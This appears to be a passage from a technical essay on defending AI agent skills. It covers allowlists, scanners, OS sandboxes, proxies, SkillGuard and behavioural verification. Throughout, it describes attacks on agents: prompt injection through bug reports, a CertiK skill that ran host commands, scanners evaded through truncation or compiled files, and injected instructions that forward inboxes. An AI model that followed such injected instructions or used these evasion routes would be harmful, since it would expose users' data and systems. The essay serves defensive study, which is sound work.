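Even when commands are read exactly, a harmless-looking allowlist entry can permit far more than the administrator intended, because common developer tools, including find and git, have options that start other programs. Listing a command together with its permitted options is safer, but takes more work and more knowledge of the command.

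A list is also useless if the code it restricts can edit it. Joshi's rules therefore also forbid an extension from granting itself rights before the user has trusted it, and require the runtime to keep standing approvals where the model can't change them. Crewroom met both rules in Joshi's own assessment, which nobody else checked. The rule on extensions matters for skills because the optional allowed-tools field lets a skill's author propose which tools should run without approval.

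### The Gemini CLI flaw

Google's Gemini CLI lets users write a rule that names a tool and, in brackets, the command it may run. For example, a rule could allow the shell tool to run only echo, which prints text. Google's advisory *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (GitHub Advisory Database, 2026) explains that older versions ignored the bracketed command in "yolo" mode, where the runtime approves tool calls automatically. In that mode, the rule for echo allowed any shell command.

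The flaw mattered most in automated pipelines, where nobody is present to approve commands. Some projects use Gemini CLI to sort bug reports that strangers post on GitHub, and Google had recommended a strict allowlist for this. A stranger could write a report that got the model to run a harmful command. Because yolo mode removed the approval prompt, these projects depended on the allowlist to block such commands, but yolo mode ignored the allowlist too.

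Google fixed the flaw in version 0.39.1, released in April 2026, by making the runtime apply the full rule in yolo mode too. Google warned that some workflows might now fail silently until their owners changed their lists. Those workflows had been running commands their lists didn't allow, and nobody had noticed because nothing had failed. Administrators can check for this kind of flaw by trying a harmless unlisted command in each mode they use and confirming the runtime refuses it.

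The same advisory covers a second flaw. When Gemini CLI ran without a user present, it automatically trusted the project folder and loaded settings from it. Novee Security, which helped find the problem, reported that an attacker's commands could run on the host before the sandbox started (quoted in The Hacker News, 2026). Google now requires someone to mark the folder as trusted before Gemini CLI loads settings from it.

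The official vulnerability record for CVE-2026-12537, Google Cloud's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in Gemini CLI CI/CD Workflows* (2026), describes only this second flaw. It links to the advisory that covers both, but a security team that read only the record would miss the allowlist failure.

### What size limits do

Size limits mainly protect the computer's disk, memory and network connection. A hostile server can keep sending data forever, and a hash check won't stop it because the installer can't finish computing the hash until the download ends. The Update Framework, a specification for software updaters, solves this by recording each file's length next to its hash in signed data. The updater stops downloading once it has received that many bytes.

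Compressed archives need a separate limit on their unpacked size. ZIP's usual compression method can shrink very repetitive data about a thousandfold, so a 10 MB archive can expand to about 10 GB and fill a disk. An archive built to do this is called a decompression bomb. The installer must count the bytes as it unpacks them, because the sizes stated inside the archive may be false. Fenoglio and colleagues limit both the download and the work their runtime does to read a package. Their runtime also rejects an archive that contains two files with the same name or a path that leads outside the package.

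Checking a file's size as well as its hash adds almost no evidence that the file is genuine. There are 2⁸⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible files of exactly 10,000 bytes and 2²⁵⁶ possible SHA-256 values, so about 2⁷⁹⁷⁴⁴ files of that size share the hash of any given script. The hash protects the script because those files are difficult to find, and knowing the right length doesn't shorten the search. A length check is still useful because it rejects some wrong files sooner and with less computation.

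### Packages that scanners read only in part

Size limits can also create a gap if the scanner's limit is lower than the installer's. Suppose a registry accepts files of up to *M* bytes, but its scanner reads only the first *R* bytes. If *M* is greater than *R*, up to *M* − *R* bytes of a file can reach users unscanned, and the registry will still show a clean verdict for the whole file.

Trail of Bits found this gap on ClawHub in its 2026 tests. OpenClaw's scanner for the registry uses a language model, and it truncated a long file before sending it to the model. The malicious code was in the part it removed, so the skill passed. VirusTotal's scanner, which ClawHub also uses, passed the skill too, though Trail of Bits could only guess that the file's length had made VirusTotal's model miss the code.

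Scanners have reason to limit how much they read, because language models cost more to run on long inputs and, as Trail of Bits notes, judge the important parts less precisely. A registry can keep its scanner's limit and refuse any file that exceeds it, which in the notation above means setting *M* no higher than *R*. This would probably inconvenience few honest authors, since most skills consist of short text files. If the registry accepts longer files, it can report that the scan was incomplete.

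Scanners may also skip whole files. Cisco's open-source skill scanner ignored hidden files, looked only for the files mentioned in SKILL.md, and didn't examine the contents of binaries or images. VentureBeat reports that none of the three major scanners for Anthropic's skills inspects bundled test files. Cisco's doesn't because the company designed it to look for attacks on the agent, not on the developer's other tools. But users install the test files with the rest of the skill, and a developer's test program may run them.

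One remedy is to refuse file types that a scanner can't read. ClawHub distributes only listed file types and allows no binaries or archives. Trail of Bits bypassed Cisco's scanner with a compiled Python file that the scanner never examined, then submitted a strict mode that rejects such files. Trail of Bits praises ClawHub's rule for blocking many attacks "without placing any meaningful limits on skill functionality."

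Invoice-export couldn't include its PDF binary on ClawHub, so its author would have to rewrite the program in Python or have the script download the binary later. A download would be worse for security, because the binary would no longer be in the package that the registry scans. Anthropic's skills for Office documents contain a Python script that can compile C code stored inside it as text. A rule against binaries would allow this script, even though it can produce a binary when it runs.

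### Packages with no code

Fenoglio and colleagues take default deny furthest. Their packages may contain written instructions, descriptions of data and a workflow, but no Python, shell scripts or compiled programs. The workflow is a diagram of steps that the runtime follows. A step can call the model or a tool, split work among several workers, join their results, validate data or produce output. The tools are programs that the runtime's operator has already set up. A package can list the tools it needs, but it can't supply their code or specify a web address, file path or shell command.

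This largely removes the interpreter problem. The runtime still interprets the package, but the workflow language has no step that runs an arbitrary program, so a hostile author can only combine tools the user has approved. Reviewers also have no compiled files to decode.

To test the design, the researchers created 716 violations of its rules, such as altered packages and calls to unapproved tools, along with 295 similar but legitimate cases. The runtime blocked every violation and accepted every legitimate case. When they removed the checks on package contents, it caught only 48.7% of the 191 violations aimed at those checks, which suggests that the checks are needed. The checks before a run took a median of less than half a second for each of three example packages.

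The tests are good evidence that the runtime enforces its designers' rules, but weaker evidence about attacks the designers didn't think of, because the same team wrote both the rules and the violations used to test them. The tests also used simulated models and services and didn't cover rollbacks to old releases or attacks on the operating system.

Users lose the freedom to install new abilities along with a package. One of the example packages reviews scientific literature, and it works only because the operator had set up tools to search for papers, look up citations and read PDFs. Invoice-export would need tools for creating PDFs and sending summaries to the accounting service. Someone still has to write that code, and the runtime has to run it as trusted code. In return, a company reviews a few shared tools instead of a script from every publisher. This seems a good trade for common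 office tasks, but it would remove most of an agent's value for a programmer who wants it to write and run its own commands.

The design also doesn't prevent prompt injection. A package's instructions still go to the model, and Fenoglio and colleagues acknowledge that malicious instructions can make it misuse an approved tool. For example, if a user let a package send summaries to the accounting service, its instructions could make the model send false ones. The researchers say that adding executable modules to the format would require another isolation boundary around them.

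## The case for confining code while it runs

Sun Microsystems' Java applets, which competed with ActiveX controls, could run without a publisher's signature because the Java runtime limited what they could do. An applet couldn't read or change the visitor's files, and it could connect only to the server it came from. From 1997, Sun let signed applets run outside the sandbox, so a user who trusted the publisher could give an applet full access.

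The applet sandbox's checks were part of the same large Java runtime that ran the applet, so a bug in the runtime could let an applet switch them off. Attackers exploited a series of these bugs in 2012 and 2013, and browser makers eventually dropped support for applets. Modern browsers still use a sandbox, but the operating system enforces it by restricting the processes that run web pages. Anthropic and OpenAI now use similar operating-system controls for the commands their agents run.

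### Why assume that hostile code gets in

In *Skill Scanning Is Not a Security Boundary* (March 2026), the security company CertiK argued that a platform for agent skills has to assume some dangerous skills will pass review, and that its runtime should limit the damage they can do. CertiK points out that Apple reviews apps for the App Store and also uses the operating system to confine each one.

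To test the registry's defences, CertiK uploaded a web-search skill to ClawHub. The code looked ordinary but had a flaw that let a remote server choose what the skill loaded. ClawHub made the skill public before VirusTotal had finished its scan, which could take hours or days. OpenClaw's own reviewer rated the skill suspicious, but it still installed without a meaningful warning. CertiK then asked an agent to use the skill and ran a command of its choice directly on the host, in this case one that only opened the calculator.

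ClawHub could close this gap by withholding a skill until every scan finishes. CertiK wants a broader change, with runtimes sandboxing third-party skills by default and enforcing the permissions each skill declares. OpenClaw's sandbox is optional, and CertiK warns that people will turn off a sandbox that breaks too many skills or prompts them too often. CertiK, which offers its own skill scanner, still recommends scanning to catch careless attackers.

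Harmful code may get past review even if review works well. Suppose a company installs 40 skills, and each has a 0.5% chance of being harmful despite passing review. If those chances are independent, the chance that at least one skill is harmful is 1 − 0.995⁴⁰, or about 18%.

Confinement is also harder to evade than scanning because it doesn't depend on what a program's code looks like. CertiK evaded ClawHub's pattern-matching rules with small changes of syntax, but a program that steals a password file has to open the file, and the operating system can block it. This works equally well for code that nobody could have reviewed in advance, such as a library the installer fetches late or a command the model has just written. Confinement also limits the harm from an honest author's mistakes.

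A company can also work out the worst case more easily. If invoice-export can read only one folder and reach only one host, the company knows which data a hostile version could steal and where it could send it.

A sandbox also reduces how often an agent has to ask the user for approval. Wiesen writes in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* that Codex had no Windows sandbox when he joined OpenAI's team in September 2025. Windows users had to either approve nearly every command, even ones that only read files, or give Codex full access. OpenAI's *Sandbox* argues that people suffer less from "approval fatigue" when they don't have to confirm every low-risk command. They can then save their attention for the few requests that go beyond the sandbox.

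### How the operating system refuses

A running program can calculate in its own memory as it likes, but it can't read a disk or send data over a network by itself. Only the kernel, the core of the operating system, controls the hardware, and the processor enforces this separation. Programs ask the kernel for access through system calls. When invoice-export's Python script opens an invoice, the following happens:

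1. Python makes a system call that contains the file's path and the kind of access it needs, which here is reading.
2. The processor pauses the script and switches to the kernel.
3. The kernel checks whether the user's account may read the file, and then checks any sandbox rules attached to the process.
4. If both checks pass, the kernel returns a number that the script can use to read the file. Otherwise it returns an error, and the file stays closed.

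Because both checks must pass, a sandbox rule can remove access the user has but can't add any. An applet could get around its restrictions by exploiting a bug in the Java runtime, but the script can get around the kernel's only if the kernel itself has a flaw.

A virtual machine adds a second kernel, called the guest kernel, which handles the script's system calls. The guest kernel controls only the virtual disk and network card that the host provides. Code that takes over the guest kernel still can't open a file on the host unless the host has shared it. To escape, the code would need a flaw in the processor or in the hypervisor, the host software that runs the virtual machine.

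### What each mechanism can restrict

| Mechanism | What it can restrict | What the code shares with the host |
|---|---|---|
| Landlock (Linux) | Files and folders by path, and on newer kernels TCP connections by port | The kernel, and everything the rules don't cover |
| Namespaces (Linux) | Which files, processes and network connections the code can see | The kernel |
| seccomp (Linux) | Which system calls the code can make, and with which numeric arguments | The kernel, though the code can reach less of it |
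| Seatbelt (macOS) | Files, network connections and messages to other programs | The kernel, and the system services the rules permit |
| Container | Visible files, processes and networks, along with memory and processor time | The kernel |
| Micro-virtual machine | Everything except the virtual devices the host provides | The processor and hypervisor, plus any shared folder |
| WebAssembly | Everything except the functions the host program provides | The host program's process |

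The Linux mechanisms work best together. A seccomp filter can block every network call, but it can't let a program open an invoice while blocking a password file, because it receives only the memory address where the path is stored. Landlock can do this by letting a process permanently give up access to everything outside chosen folders. Namespaces hide system resources from a process, so a process in an empty network namespace has no network to connect to.

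Willison (2025), in *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis*, found that Codex on Linux used Landlock to restrict file access and seccomp to restrict network access. OpenAI now tells Linux users to install bubblewrap, a small program that builds a sandbox from namespaces and that Claude Code also uses. According to the documentation site Mintlify, Codex's bubblewrap sandbox gives a command read-only access to the whole file system, then makes selected folders writable.

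Sharing a kernel is the main risk of all the Linux mechanisms and of containers, which combine several of them. Linux has more than 300 system calls, and a bug in any one that the sandboxed code can reach might let that code take control of the machine. Micro-virtual machines, which are stripped-down virtual machines with few virtual devices, reduce this risk. Amazon's Firecracker can start one in about an eighth of a second.

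WebAssembly is a format for compiled programs that can't make system calls. The program runs in its own block of memory and can call only the functions that the host program gives it, so it can't open files unless the host provides a function for that. However, Invoice-export's author would have to recompile the PDF binary for WebAssembly, and many Python libraries wouldn't work without changes. Like the Java runtime, a WebAssembly runtime does its checking inside the host process, so its developers have to get the checks right.

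The strongest isolation isn't always practical on a laptop. Wiesen considered Windows Sandbox, Microsoft's disposable virtual machine, and called it "a much stronger box". He rejected it because Codex has to work on the developer's actual project with the developer's own tools, and because Windows Home doesn't include it. OpenAI's *Sandbox security*, however, recommends virtual machines or similar isolated computers for applications that developers build on the company's models, and separate environments for users whose data must stay apart. A server can start each job with a fresh copy of the files it needs, so isolation interferes much less with the work.

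### Why host names need a proxy

Invoice-export's author declares a host name, but the system call that opens a connection contains a numeric address, which the program has usually looked up in a separate step. A rule based on addresses would be unreliable, because services change their addresses and large hosting companies put many unrelated sites behind the same address.

The usual solution is a proxy, a program that makes connections for other programs. The sandbox blocks every connection except the one to the proxy, and the script requests the accounting service from it by name. If the name is on an allowlist, the proxy looks up the address itself and connects. The proxy must run outside the sandbox because it needs the network access that the script lacks, and because hostile code could tamper with a proxy inside the sandbox.

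Anthropic uses this design in Claude Code. On Linux, a command runs in a network namespace with no connection to the user's network. According to Anthropic's description, the command can reach the network only through a local socket (a channel between programs on one machine) that leads to the proxy. On macOS, Seatbelt blocks connections to anything but the proxy. Claude Code gives each command the proxy's address in environment variables, which common tools such as curl and npm read. Tools that ignore the variables, including plain ssh and most database drivers, can't connect even to an allowed host.

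OpenAI's first Windows prototype relied on proxy variables instead of the Windows firewall, because the team didn't want to ask users for the administrator rights a firewall rule requires. The variables pointed to a dead address, so tools that used them couldn't connect. A program that opened its own connection could still reach the internet, and Wiesen calls the protection "only advisory". OpenAI fixed this by running commands under a separate Windows account and adding a firewall rule that blocks outbound traffic from that account. Users now have to grant administrator rights once, during setup.

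The proxy also has to check which address an allowed name resolves to, because it could be the user's own machine or the address where cloud servers obtain their credentials. Claude Code's proxy originally connected to whatever address the name resolved to. Since version 2.1.284, it has refused names that resolve only to such local addresses, unless the user has also allowed the address.

Claude Code can also use the proxy to protect credentials. Suppose invoice-export needs a token to log in to the accounting service. The user can "mask" the token, so the script receives only a placeholder. The script puts the placeholder in its request, and the proxy replaces it with the real token if the request is going to the accounting service. A malicious script can copy the placeholder, but it is useless elsewhere. The proxy must decrypt the request to make the replacement, and Anthropic still labels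 that feature experimental.

Without decryption, the proxy can check only the host name that the program supplies. Anthropic warns that code may be able to disguise a connection to a forbidden host as one to an allowed host, and recommends that companies that need to prevent this use a proxy that decrypts and inspects traffic. It also warns against allowing broad domains such as github.com, where anyone can open an account and receive stolen data. Invoice-export is easier to confine because it needs to reach only one host, which belongs to a service the company already uses.

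### The sandboxes in Claude Code and Codex

Anthropic's and OpenAI's sandboxes both let a command write to the project folder but not to most of the disk, and both block network access until the user or a setting grants it. By default, commands can read almost anywhere, because compilers, test programs and other developer tools need files from all over the machine.

Anthropic acknowledges that this lets a command read credential files unless the user blocks them. If the user doesn't, the network rules have to stop the command from sending the contents out. The file and network rules depend on each other, since a command with unrestricted network access could send out SSH keys, and a command that can write anywhere could change the system to gain network access.

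Both sandboxes protect some files inside the project folder. Claude Code makes Git's hooks and its own settings, skills and hooks read-only to sandboxed commands. If a command could edit these files, it could add a hook that later runs outside the sandbox. Codex protects the .git, .codex and .agents folders for similar reasons. Joshi adds that a rule protecting a path should also prevent code from renaming the protected item or the folders above it. Otherwise code could move the protected file to a path the rule doesn't cover.

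Codex applies its sandbox by default, while Claude Code users have to turn theirs on. They can then choose "auto-allow" mode, in which most sandboxed commands run without a prompt, even when they change files. Codex's usual setting also lets commands run freely inside the sandbox and asks the user before one goes outside it. Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers only shell commands, so Anthropic advises users who also want to confine hooks and MCP servers to run all of Claude Code inside a container or Anthropic's separate sandbox program.

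Codex also has a native Windows sandbox, which OpenAI had to build from parts because Windows offered nothing suitable. Wiesen's team created an artificial identity used only by the sandbox and gave it write access to the project folder. Windows then lets a sandboxed command change a file only if the account running it has permission and so does an identity on a restricted list, which includes the artificial one. The team decided against marking the project folder as "low integrity", a built-in Windows label, because that would have opened the folder to every low-integrity program on the machine.

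Wiesen also rejected AppContainer, Windows' own sandbox for apps, because it suits programs whose exact needs are known in advance. A coding agent's needs aren't, since it may call any tool on the machine. But the objection hardly applies to invoice-export, whose author can list the two folders and one host it needs before anyone installs it. A runtime could therefore confine a single skill much more tightly than the agent as a whole.

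### From a declared permission to an enforced rule

Anthropic's and OpenAI's sandboxes mostly take their limits from the user's or company's settings. To enforce the separate permissions that CertiK wants for each skill, a runtime would have to turn a manifest into operating-system rules. It could do so in five steps:

1. **Parse the manifest.** The runtime reads each request and converts folder names into full paths. It grants nothing for an entry it can't understand.
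2. **Intersect the requests with the user's policy.** If *R* is the access the package requests and *U* is the access the user or employer permits, the package receives *G* = *R* ∩ *U*.
3. **Start the process under the result.** A small launcher applies *G* to itself and then loads the script, so the script never runs without the limits. The launcher also needs read access to Python and its libraries, or the script couldn't start.
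4. **Pass the limits to child processes.** When the script starts the PDF binary, the kernel applies the same limits to the binary.
5. **Log refusals.** The runtime records which process attempted which operation, and which rule refused it.

A skill gets only the access that it requests and the company permits. If invoice-export requests the user's whole home folder but the company permits only the finance folder, it gets the finance folder. If it requests one host and the company permits twenty, it gets the one it requested. Under a generous policy, a skill that requests too much access can still get it, so inaccurate declarations weaken this step.

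Without the fourth step, a script could escape its limits by starting another program. Landlock and seccomp rules pass to child processes automatically, and Wiesen writes that Codex also keeps every descendant of a command inside the sandbox. Refusal logs help investigators and also show honest authors which folders they forgot to declare. Claude Code names a blocked host in the command's result, which gives the model the reason the command failed.

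Suppose invoice-export runs under these rules with exactly the access its author declared. The table follows four operations.

| Operation | What the kernel or proxy checks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The PDF binary writes a file to the output folder | The binary has inherited the script's limits, and the path is in the writable folder | Permitted |
| The script sends the summary to the accounting service | The connection goes to the proxy, which finds the host on its allowlist | Permitted |
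| The script opens the user's saved passwords | The path isn't in any folder the script can read | Refused |
| The script tries to send data to another host | The kernel blocks a direct connection, and the proxy refuses the host name | Refused |

The last two refusals don't depend on anyone noticing that the script was hostile. Under the default settings of Claude Code or Codex, the script could probably have read the password file, and only the network rule would have stopped it from sending the contents to another host. The script could also hide invoice data in the permitted summary, though this would help an attacker only if they could read what the accounting service received.

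### SkillGuard

In *SkillGuard*, Pan, Sun and colleagues (2026) built and tested a permission system for skills. They modelled it on Android, where each app lists the permissions it wants. The system uses hooks to check each tool call before the runtime carries it out.

A SkillGuard manifest is a JSON file with a list of permissions. Each entry names a capability, such as reading files or posting data to the web, and an effect, which is to allow the action, deny it or ask the user. An entry can also have constraints that limit it to the project folder or certain paths, or that block commands matching a pattern. The vocabulary covers 21 kinds of object in eight groups, including files, secrets, network services and the agent's own context.

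SkillGuard loads default permissions at the start of a session and adds a skill's permissions when the model loads that skill. Before each tool call, it translates the call into a capability and looks for a matching permission. The user can approve a sensitive action once or for the session, and a session approval keeps the original constraints. Because the permissions go into one policy for the session, one skill could apparently use a permission that another declared.

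Shell commands need an extra step because a single tool call can run a script that performs many operations. SkillGuard uses a second, read-only agent to inspect the command and any script it mentions, and predict which capabilities they need. SkillGuard checks those capabilities against the policy too, and blocks the command if the analysis fails. In one test, an attacker had added a "backup" script to a skill for editing Word documents. The second agent found that the script would post data to the web, which the manifest didn't declare, so SkillGuard blocked it.

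To check their vocabulary, Pan and colleagues collected 1,260 skills from a public marketplace, 20 from each of its 63 categories. Of these, 784 contained explicit instructions to act on a file, service or other resource. The vocabulary covered 1,407 of the 1,408 objects mentioned, but some of its terms are very broad. A permission to post data to the web, for example, doesn't specify the destination.

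The main test used 50 cases from SkillInject, a collection that pairs safe skills with versions containing harmful instructions. Each case had a "contextual" attack, written to blend in with the skill, and an "obvious" one. Two researchers wrote the manifests from the safe versions, listing 171 permissions in total, an average of 7.4 per skill. Those figures imply about 23 distinct skills, so several cases probably share a skill. A language model judged whether each attack succeeded and whether the agent completed the legitimate task.

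The table shows the results without SkillGuard and then with it. The last column comes from the runs with contextual attacks and leaves out the destructive ones.

| Runtime and model | Contextual attacks that succeeded | Obvious attacks that succeeded | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39 → 27 of 50 | 28 → 18 of 50 | 39 → 39 of 42 |
| Codex CLI, GPT-5.4-mini | 12 → 3 of 50 | 24 → 7 of 50 | 40 → 32 of 41 |
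| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 → 1 of 50 | 3 → 2 of 50 | 29 → 29 of 41 |
| All three | 53 → 31 of 150 | 55 → 27 of 150 | 108 → 100 of 124 |

Contextual attacks succeeded in 35.3% of runs without SkillGuard and 20.7% with it. For obvious attacks, the rate fell from 36.7% to 18.0%. SkillGuard prevented roughly half of the successful attacks, which is useful but far from complete protection. All of the lost tasks were on Codex, where completion fell from 97.6% to 78.0%. Pan and colleagues call this decrease slight, but losing about one task in five would probably matter to a programmer. Claude Code's low attack success rate is partly a sign of weakness, because it also failed at many legitimate tasks.

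Runs with SkillGuard used 24.7% more tokens on average. The average Codex run went from 190 to 365 seconds because the agent kept making new plans after a refusal. On Claude Code, the average fell from 338 to 193 seconds because the agent tended to stop when blocked.

In these tests SkillGuard automatically approved every request that the manifest declared. A real user might have refused some of them, so the researchers regard their results as a lower bound on the protection. But the researchers wrote the manifests from the safe skills, which may have inflated the results. This setup matches an attack in which someone alters an honest author's skill but not its manifest. A malicious publisher would write the manifest too, and could declare whatever permissions the attack required. The researchers also used smaller models to limit cost, so the figures may differ for stronger ones.

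The attacks that got through mostly used permissions the skill already had. One skill contained an instruction to forward every email in the inbox to an outside address, and its manifest already allowed it to send email. Another contained an instruction to replace politically sensitive words in a document, which required only ordinary editing permissions. Pan and colleagues propose limiting network permissions to particular domains or web addresses. This would have stopped the Word skill from sending documents to an attacker's server even if its manifest had allowed web posting. It wouldn't necessarily stop the forwarded emails, which could go through the same email service as legitimate ones, so a rule would also have to limit the recipients.

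### Checking tool calls or system calls

SkillGuard's hooks receive the tool's name and arguments before an action starts. A hook could also consider the user's request and the skill the agent is using. But when the agent runs invoice-export's script, the tool call contains only the command, and the script's later operations don't pass through the hook. SkillGuard can block the script from opening a password file only if its second agent predicted this from the code, and that agent can't read the PDF binary or anything the script downloads later.

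The kernel can block a script from opening the password file even if nobody predicted the attempt, but it has no record of what the user asked for. If a user asks an agent to delete last year's invoices, and a malicious skill later causes it to delete this year's, the kernel receives the same kind of system call both times. *AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives prompt injection as another example. Harmful instructions inside a tool's reply are ordinary text, and reading them breaks no system-call rule.

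In the case of the forwarded emails, a hook can compare the recipient with the user's request, provided that the address appears in the tool call. A network rule can detect only an encrypted connection to the email service, whether the agent is sending one requested reply or the whole inbox. In the case of the password file, the kernel is better placed to block the harmful operation, because it happens inside a script that the user had good reason to run.

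Claude Code checks the text of a command against permission rules before the command runs, then uses a sandbox to limit the running process. Anthropic says the sandbox holds "even if an allowed command does more than its name suggests." But a developer may write a rule for one layer without writing its equivalent for the other. For example, a sandbox rule that stops shell commands from reading a file doesn't stop Claude Code's own file-reading tool.

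Zou and colleagues want to derive the two checks from one set of permissions. Their proposed system would work out what a tool call is meant to do, convert that into limits on system calls, and watch every process the tool starts. It would use eBPF, a Linux feature for running small checking programs inside the kernel. If the agent called invoice-export to process March's invoices, the system could in principle open the March folder for that call alone. Their paper supports the design with a security analysis and a comparison with existing systems. The conversion will be the hard part, because the system has to infer which files and hosts a task needs from a request in ordinary language. A mistake could block legitimate work or give a hostile script access that the task didn't need.

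## The case for verifying behaviour before granting trust

A signature shows who published invoice-export, and a sandbox limits what it can reach, but neither shows whether the skill does what its author declared. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (Metere, 2026) argues that a runtime should treat every skill as untrusted code until someone has checked its behaviour, even if a trusted publisher signed it.

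The main argument for verifying a skill's behaviour first is that it saves people's attention. Without verification, the runtime has to ask a person before every action it can't undo. Suppose a company runs invoice-export 50 times a day, and each run sends the accounting service a summary that can't be recalled. That skill alone causes 50 prompts a day. Forty such skills would cause 2,000, and Metere expects people to start approving them without reading. If someone checks the skill once, the runtime can stop prompting for whatever the check covered.

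Metere is affiliated with Enclawed, LLC, and the design comes from an open-source runtime called enclawed, so the company has an interest in other developers adopting it.

### Four levels of verification

In Metere's scheme, a skill's manifest must give its declared capabilities, its signer, a version number, a confidentiality label and a verification level. The runtime loads a skill in seven steps, before it reads anything from outside, and refuses the skill if any step fails:

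1. Read the manifest, and reject it if it lacks a required field or contains an unknown one.
2. Find the signer on a locked list of trusted signers.
3. Check the signature on the manifest and the skill's contents.
4. Check that the signer has authority to sign material with this confidentiality label.
5. Check that the user has clearance for that material.
6. Check that the signer has authority to award the verification level in the manifest.
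7. Register the declared capabilities and the level with the gate, the part of the runtime that decides whether each tool call may go ahead.

The sixth step separates the right to sign a skill from the right to vouch for its behaviour. A signature alone leaves the skill at the lowest of four levels, and a publisher with a trusted key can't promote its own skill to "tested" unless the company has given it that authority.

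| Level | What someone has established | When the runtime asks a person |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified | Nothing about the skill's behaviour | Before every irreversible action, even one the manifest declares |
| Declared | A trusted signer has examined the skill and vouches that it stays within its declared capabilities | Only before irreversible actions outside the declared set |
| Tested | The skill has also passed trial runs with agents told to be destructive | As for "declared", and the runtime ends the session if its log stops matching what happened |
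| Formal | A tool has also produced a proof, which a program can check, that the skill stays within its declared capabilities | As for "tested" |

Metere calls the formal level "aspirational at the time of writing." At every level, actions the runtime can undo go ahead without a prompt. For example, the runtime can hold a file change in memory until it confirms that the operation succeeded. A company can also use a written policy or a remote service to answer prompts instead of a person.

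Moving a skill from "unverified" to "declared" removes most of the prompts, based on one person's reading of the skill. The "tested" and "formal" levels require much better evidence but don't reduce the prompts further. A company that adopted the scheme mainly to save staff time would therefore have little reason to go beyond "declared".

The paper is inconsistent about what happens when a skill attempts something its manifest doesn't declare. In one passage the gate blocks the call, and in another a person can approve it. Blocking is safer, but it would break any legitimate skill whose author forgot to declare an action it needs.

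The levels can't change during a session. Metere chose fixed levels over a numerical trust score because an agent might argue its way to a higher score. An agent needs approval to edit a loaded skill, and the runtime logs the attempt along with hashes of the old and new contents. Someone then has to verify the edited skill again before the next session.

### Comparing the log with the files

A trial run for the tested level passes if the changes found by comparing the files before and after the run match the actions that the runtime's log records as approved and completed. Each change or action is listed as an operation and its target, such as "write, march.pdf", and every entry must appear the same number of times in both lists.

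The comparison catches an action that bypassed the gate, a false log entry, an approved action that silently failed, and an action that affected the wrong target. If invoice-export writes two PDFs and the log lists both, the run passes. If its script also changes AGENTS.md, the run fails because that change has no matching entry. But if the script puts an attacker's bank details into march.pdf, the run passes, because the entries don't include the file's contents. The run also passes if the script reads saved passwords and secretly sends them out, because that changes no files. Metere acknowledges both gaps.

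In the trials, language-model agents with destructive instructions work on a folder of business documents. Metere simulated 27,000 runs, some clean and some with a deliberate fault. The comparison passed every clean run and failed every faulty one, but the faults were the four kinds it catches by definition, so this mainly confirms that the program compares the two lists correctly.

In a second test, ten families of language models wrote 4,816 adversarial requests, and the open-source runtime blocked 76.3% of them and no legitimate requests. Metere says the adversarial requests that got through contained no real fault.

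A bigger problem is that the criterion tests the gate more than the skill. In the simulations the gate approved every request, so an agent could have deleted every document and still passed, as long as the log recorded each deletion. A pass shows that the log is accurate, but finding out whether a skill stays within its manifest requires comparing its behaviour with the manifest.

### Comparing the manifest with the code

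Wu and colleagues at the security company Palo Alto Networks make that comparison before installation, using a method called Behavioral Integrity Verification. A parser reads the manifest's structured fields and a language model reads its prose description, and together they produce the declared set *D*. The actual set *A* comes from a separate program that analyses the code and a language model that reads the instructions.

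The 29 capabilities fall into seven groups. Seven of the capabilities concern files, with separate entries for reading project files, reading sensitive files, listing a folder and deleting. Five cover instructions that manipulate the agent, such as telling it to hide its actions from the user.

Invoice-export's author declared three kinds of access, so *D* = {read project files, write files, send web requests}. But the script must also start the PDF binary and list the invoice folder to find the files. An accurate analysis would therefore find two undeclared capabilities in an honest skill. The table shows how the result changes in other versions.

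| Version of invoice-export | Undeclared (*A* ∖ *D*) | Unused (*D* ∖ *A*) |
|---|---|---|
| The honest original | List a folder, start a process | None |
| The author copied a manifest that also requests deletion | List a folder, start a process | Delete files |
| The script also reads saved passwords | List a folder, start a process, read credentials | None |
| The script sends the invoices to a second host | List a folder, start a process | None |

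The last version steals data but gives the same result as the legitimate one. The analysis records that data leaves over the network, but not where it goes.

The method analyses some languages better than others. For Python, it parses the program and follows data between functions, so it can connect a password read in one function with a web request in another. For JavaScript and shell scripts, it searches for patterns and connects them only within one file, so it misses a theft whose steps are split across two files. It has no analyser for compiled programs such as the PDF binary. It also misses operations that are determined only when a program runs.

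### What the comparison found

Wu and colleagues found 250,706 mismatches in 49,943 OpenClaw skills, or about five per skill. The figure quoted earlier, that 80.0% of skills have a mismatch, counts skills by name and leaves out mismatches that didn't fit any group when the researchers sorted them by similarity. Counting every skill separately and including all mismatches gives 91.0%, which is a better measure of how many skills fail the comparison.

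Both figures include errors by Claude Opus 4.6, the language model that reads the prose. The researchers require it to quote a passage for each capability it claims, and they discard the 5.7% of claims whose quotation isn't in the skill. In a sample of 69 skills, two other language models upheld only 61.1% of the method's capability claims. Approval was higher from two human reviewers, who examined 150 mismatches. Both could reach a decision on 122, and they judged that the evidence supported between 87.7% and 97.5% of those.

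The split between 81.1% oversight and 18.9% adversarial intent is less certain, because the human reviewers didn't check it. Fixed rules assigned 45.9% of the labels and Claude Opus 4.6 assigned the rest. One rule labels credential access combined with outbound traffic as credential theft. The invoice-export script might match this rule if its author forgot to declare that it logs in to the accounting service with a token.

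The split also combines unused permissions with undeclared capabilities, which are very different kinds of mismatch. An unused permission is rarely an attack, and Wu and colleagues indicate that most of the adversarial labels went to undeclared capabilities. If all of them did, about 31% of the undeclared capabilities in the classified groups would be labelled adversarial. The method classed 8.8% of whole skills as malicious.

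How often the method attributed adversarial intent to a mismatch depended on the kind of capability involved. The rate was 56% for credentials, but only 12% for starting a process and 10% for files. Given those rates, the two undeclared capabilities in the honest invoice-export program should prompt a request to fix the manifest, while undeclared password reading should prompt an investigation.

The researchers also used the comparison to detect malicious skills. A language model received the skill together with the list of mismatches and judged whether it was safe, and a fixed rule could overrule a verdict of "safe" if the evidence was serious enough. They tested this on 906 skills, of which 404 were malicious. Precision, the share of warnings that were correct, was 97.2%. Recall, the share of malicious skills it caught, was 92.8%. The F1 score, which combines the two, is

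2 × 0.972 × 0.928 / (0.972 + 0.928) ≈ 0.949.

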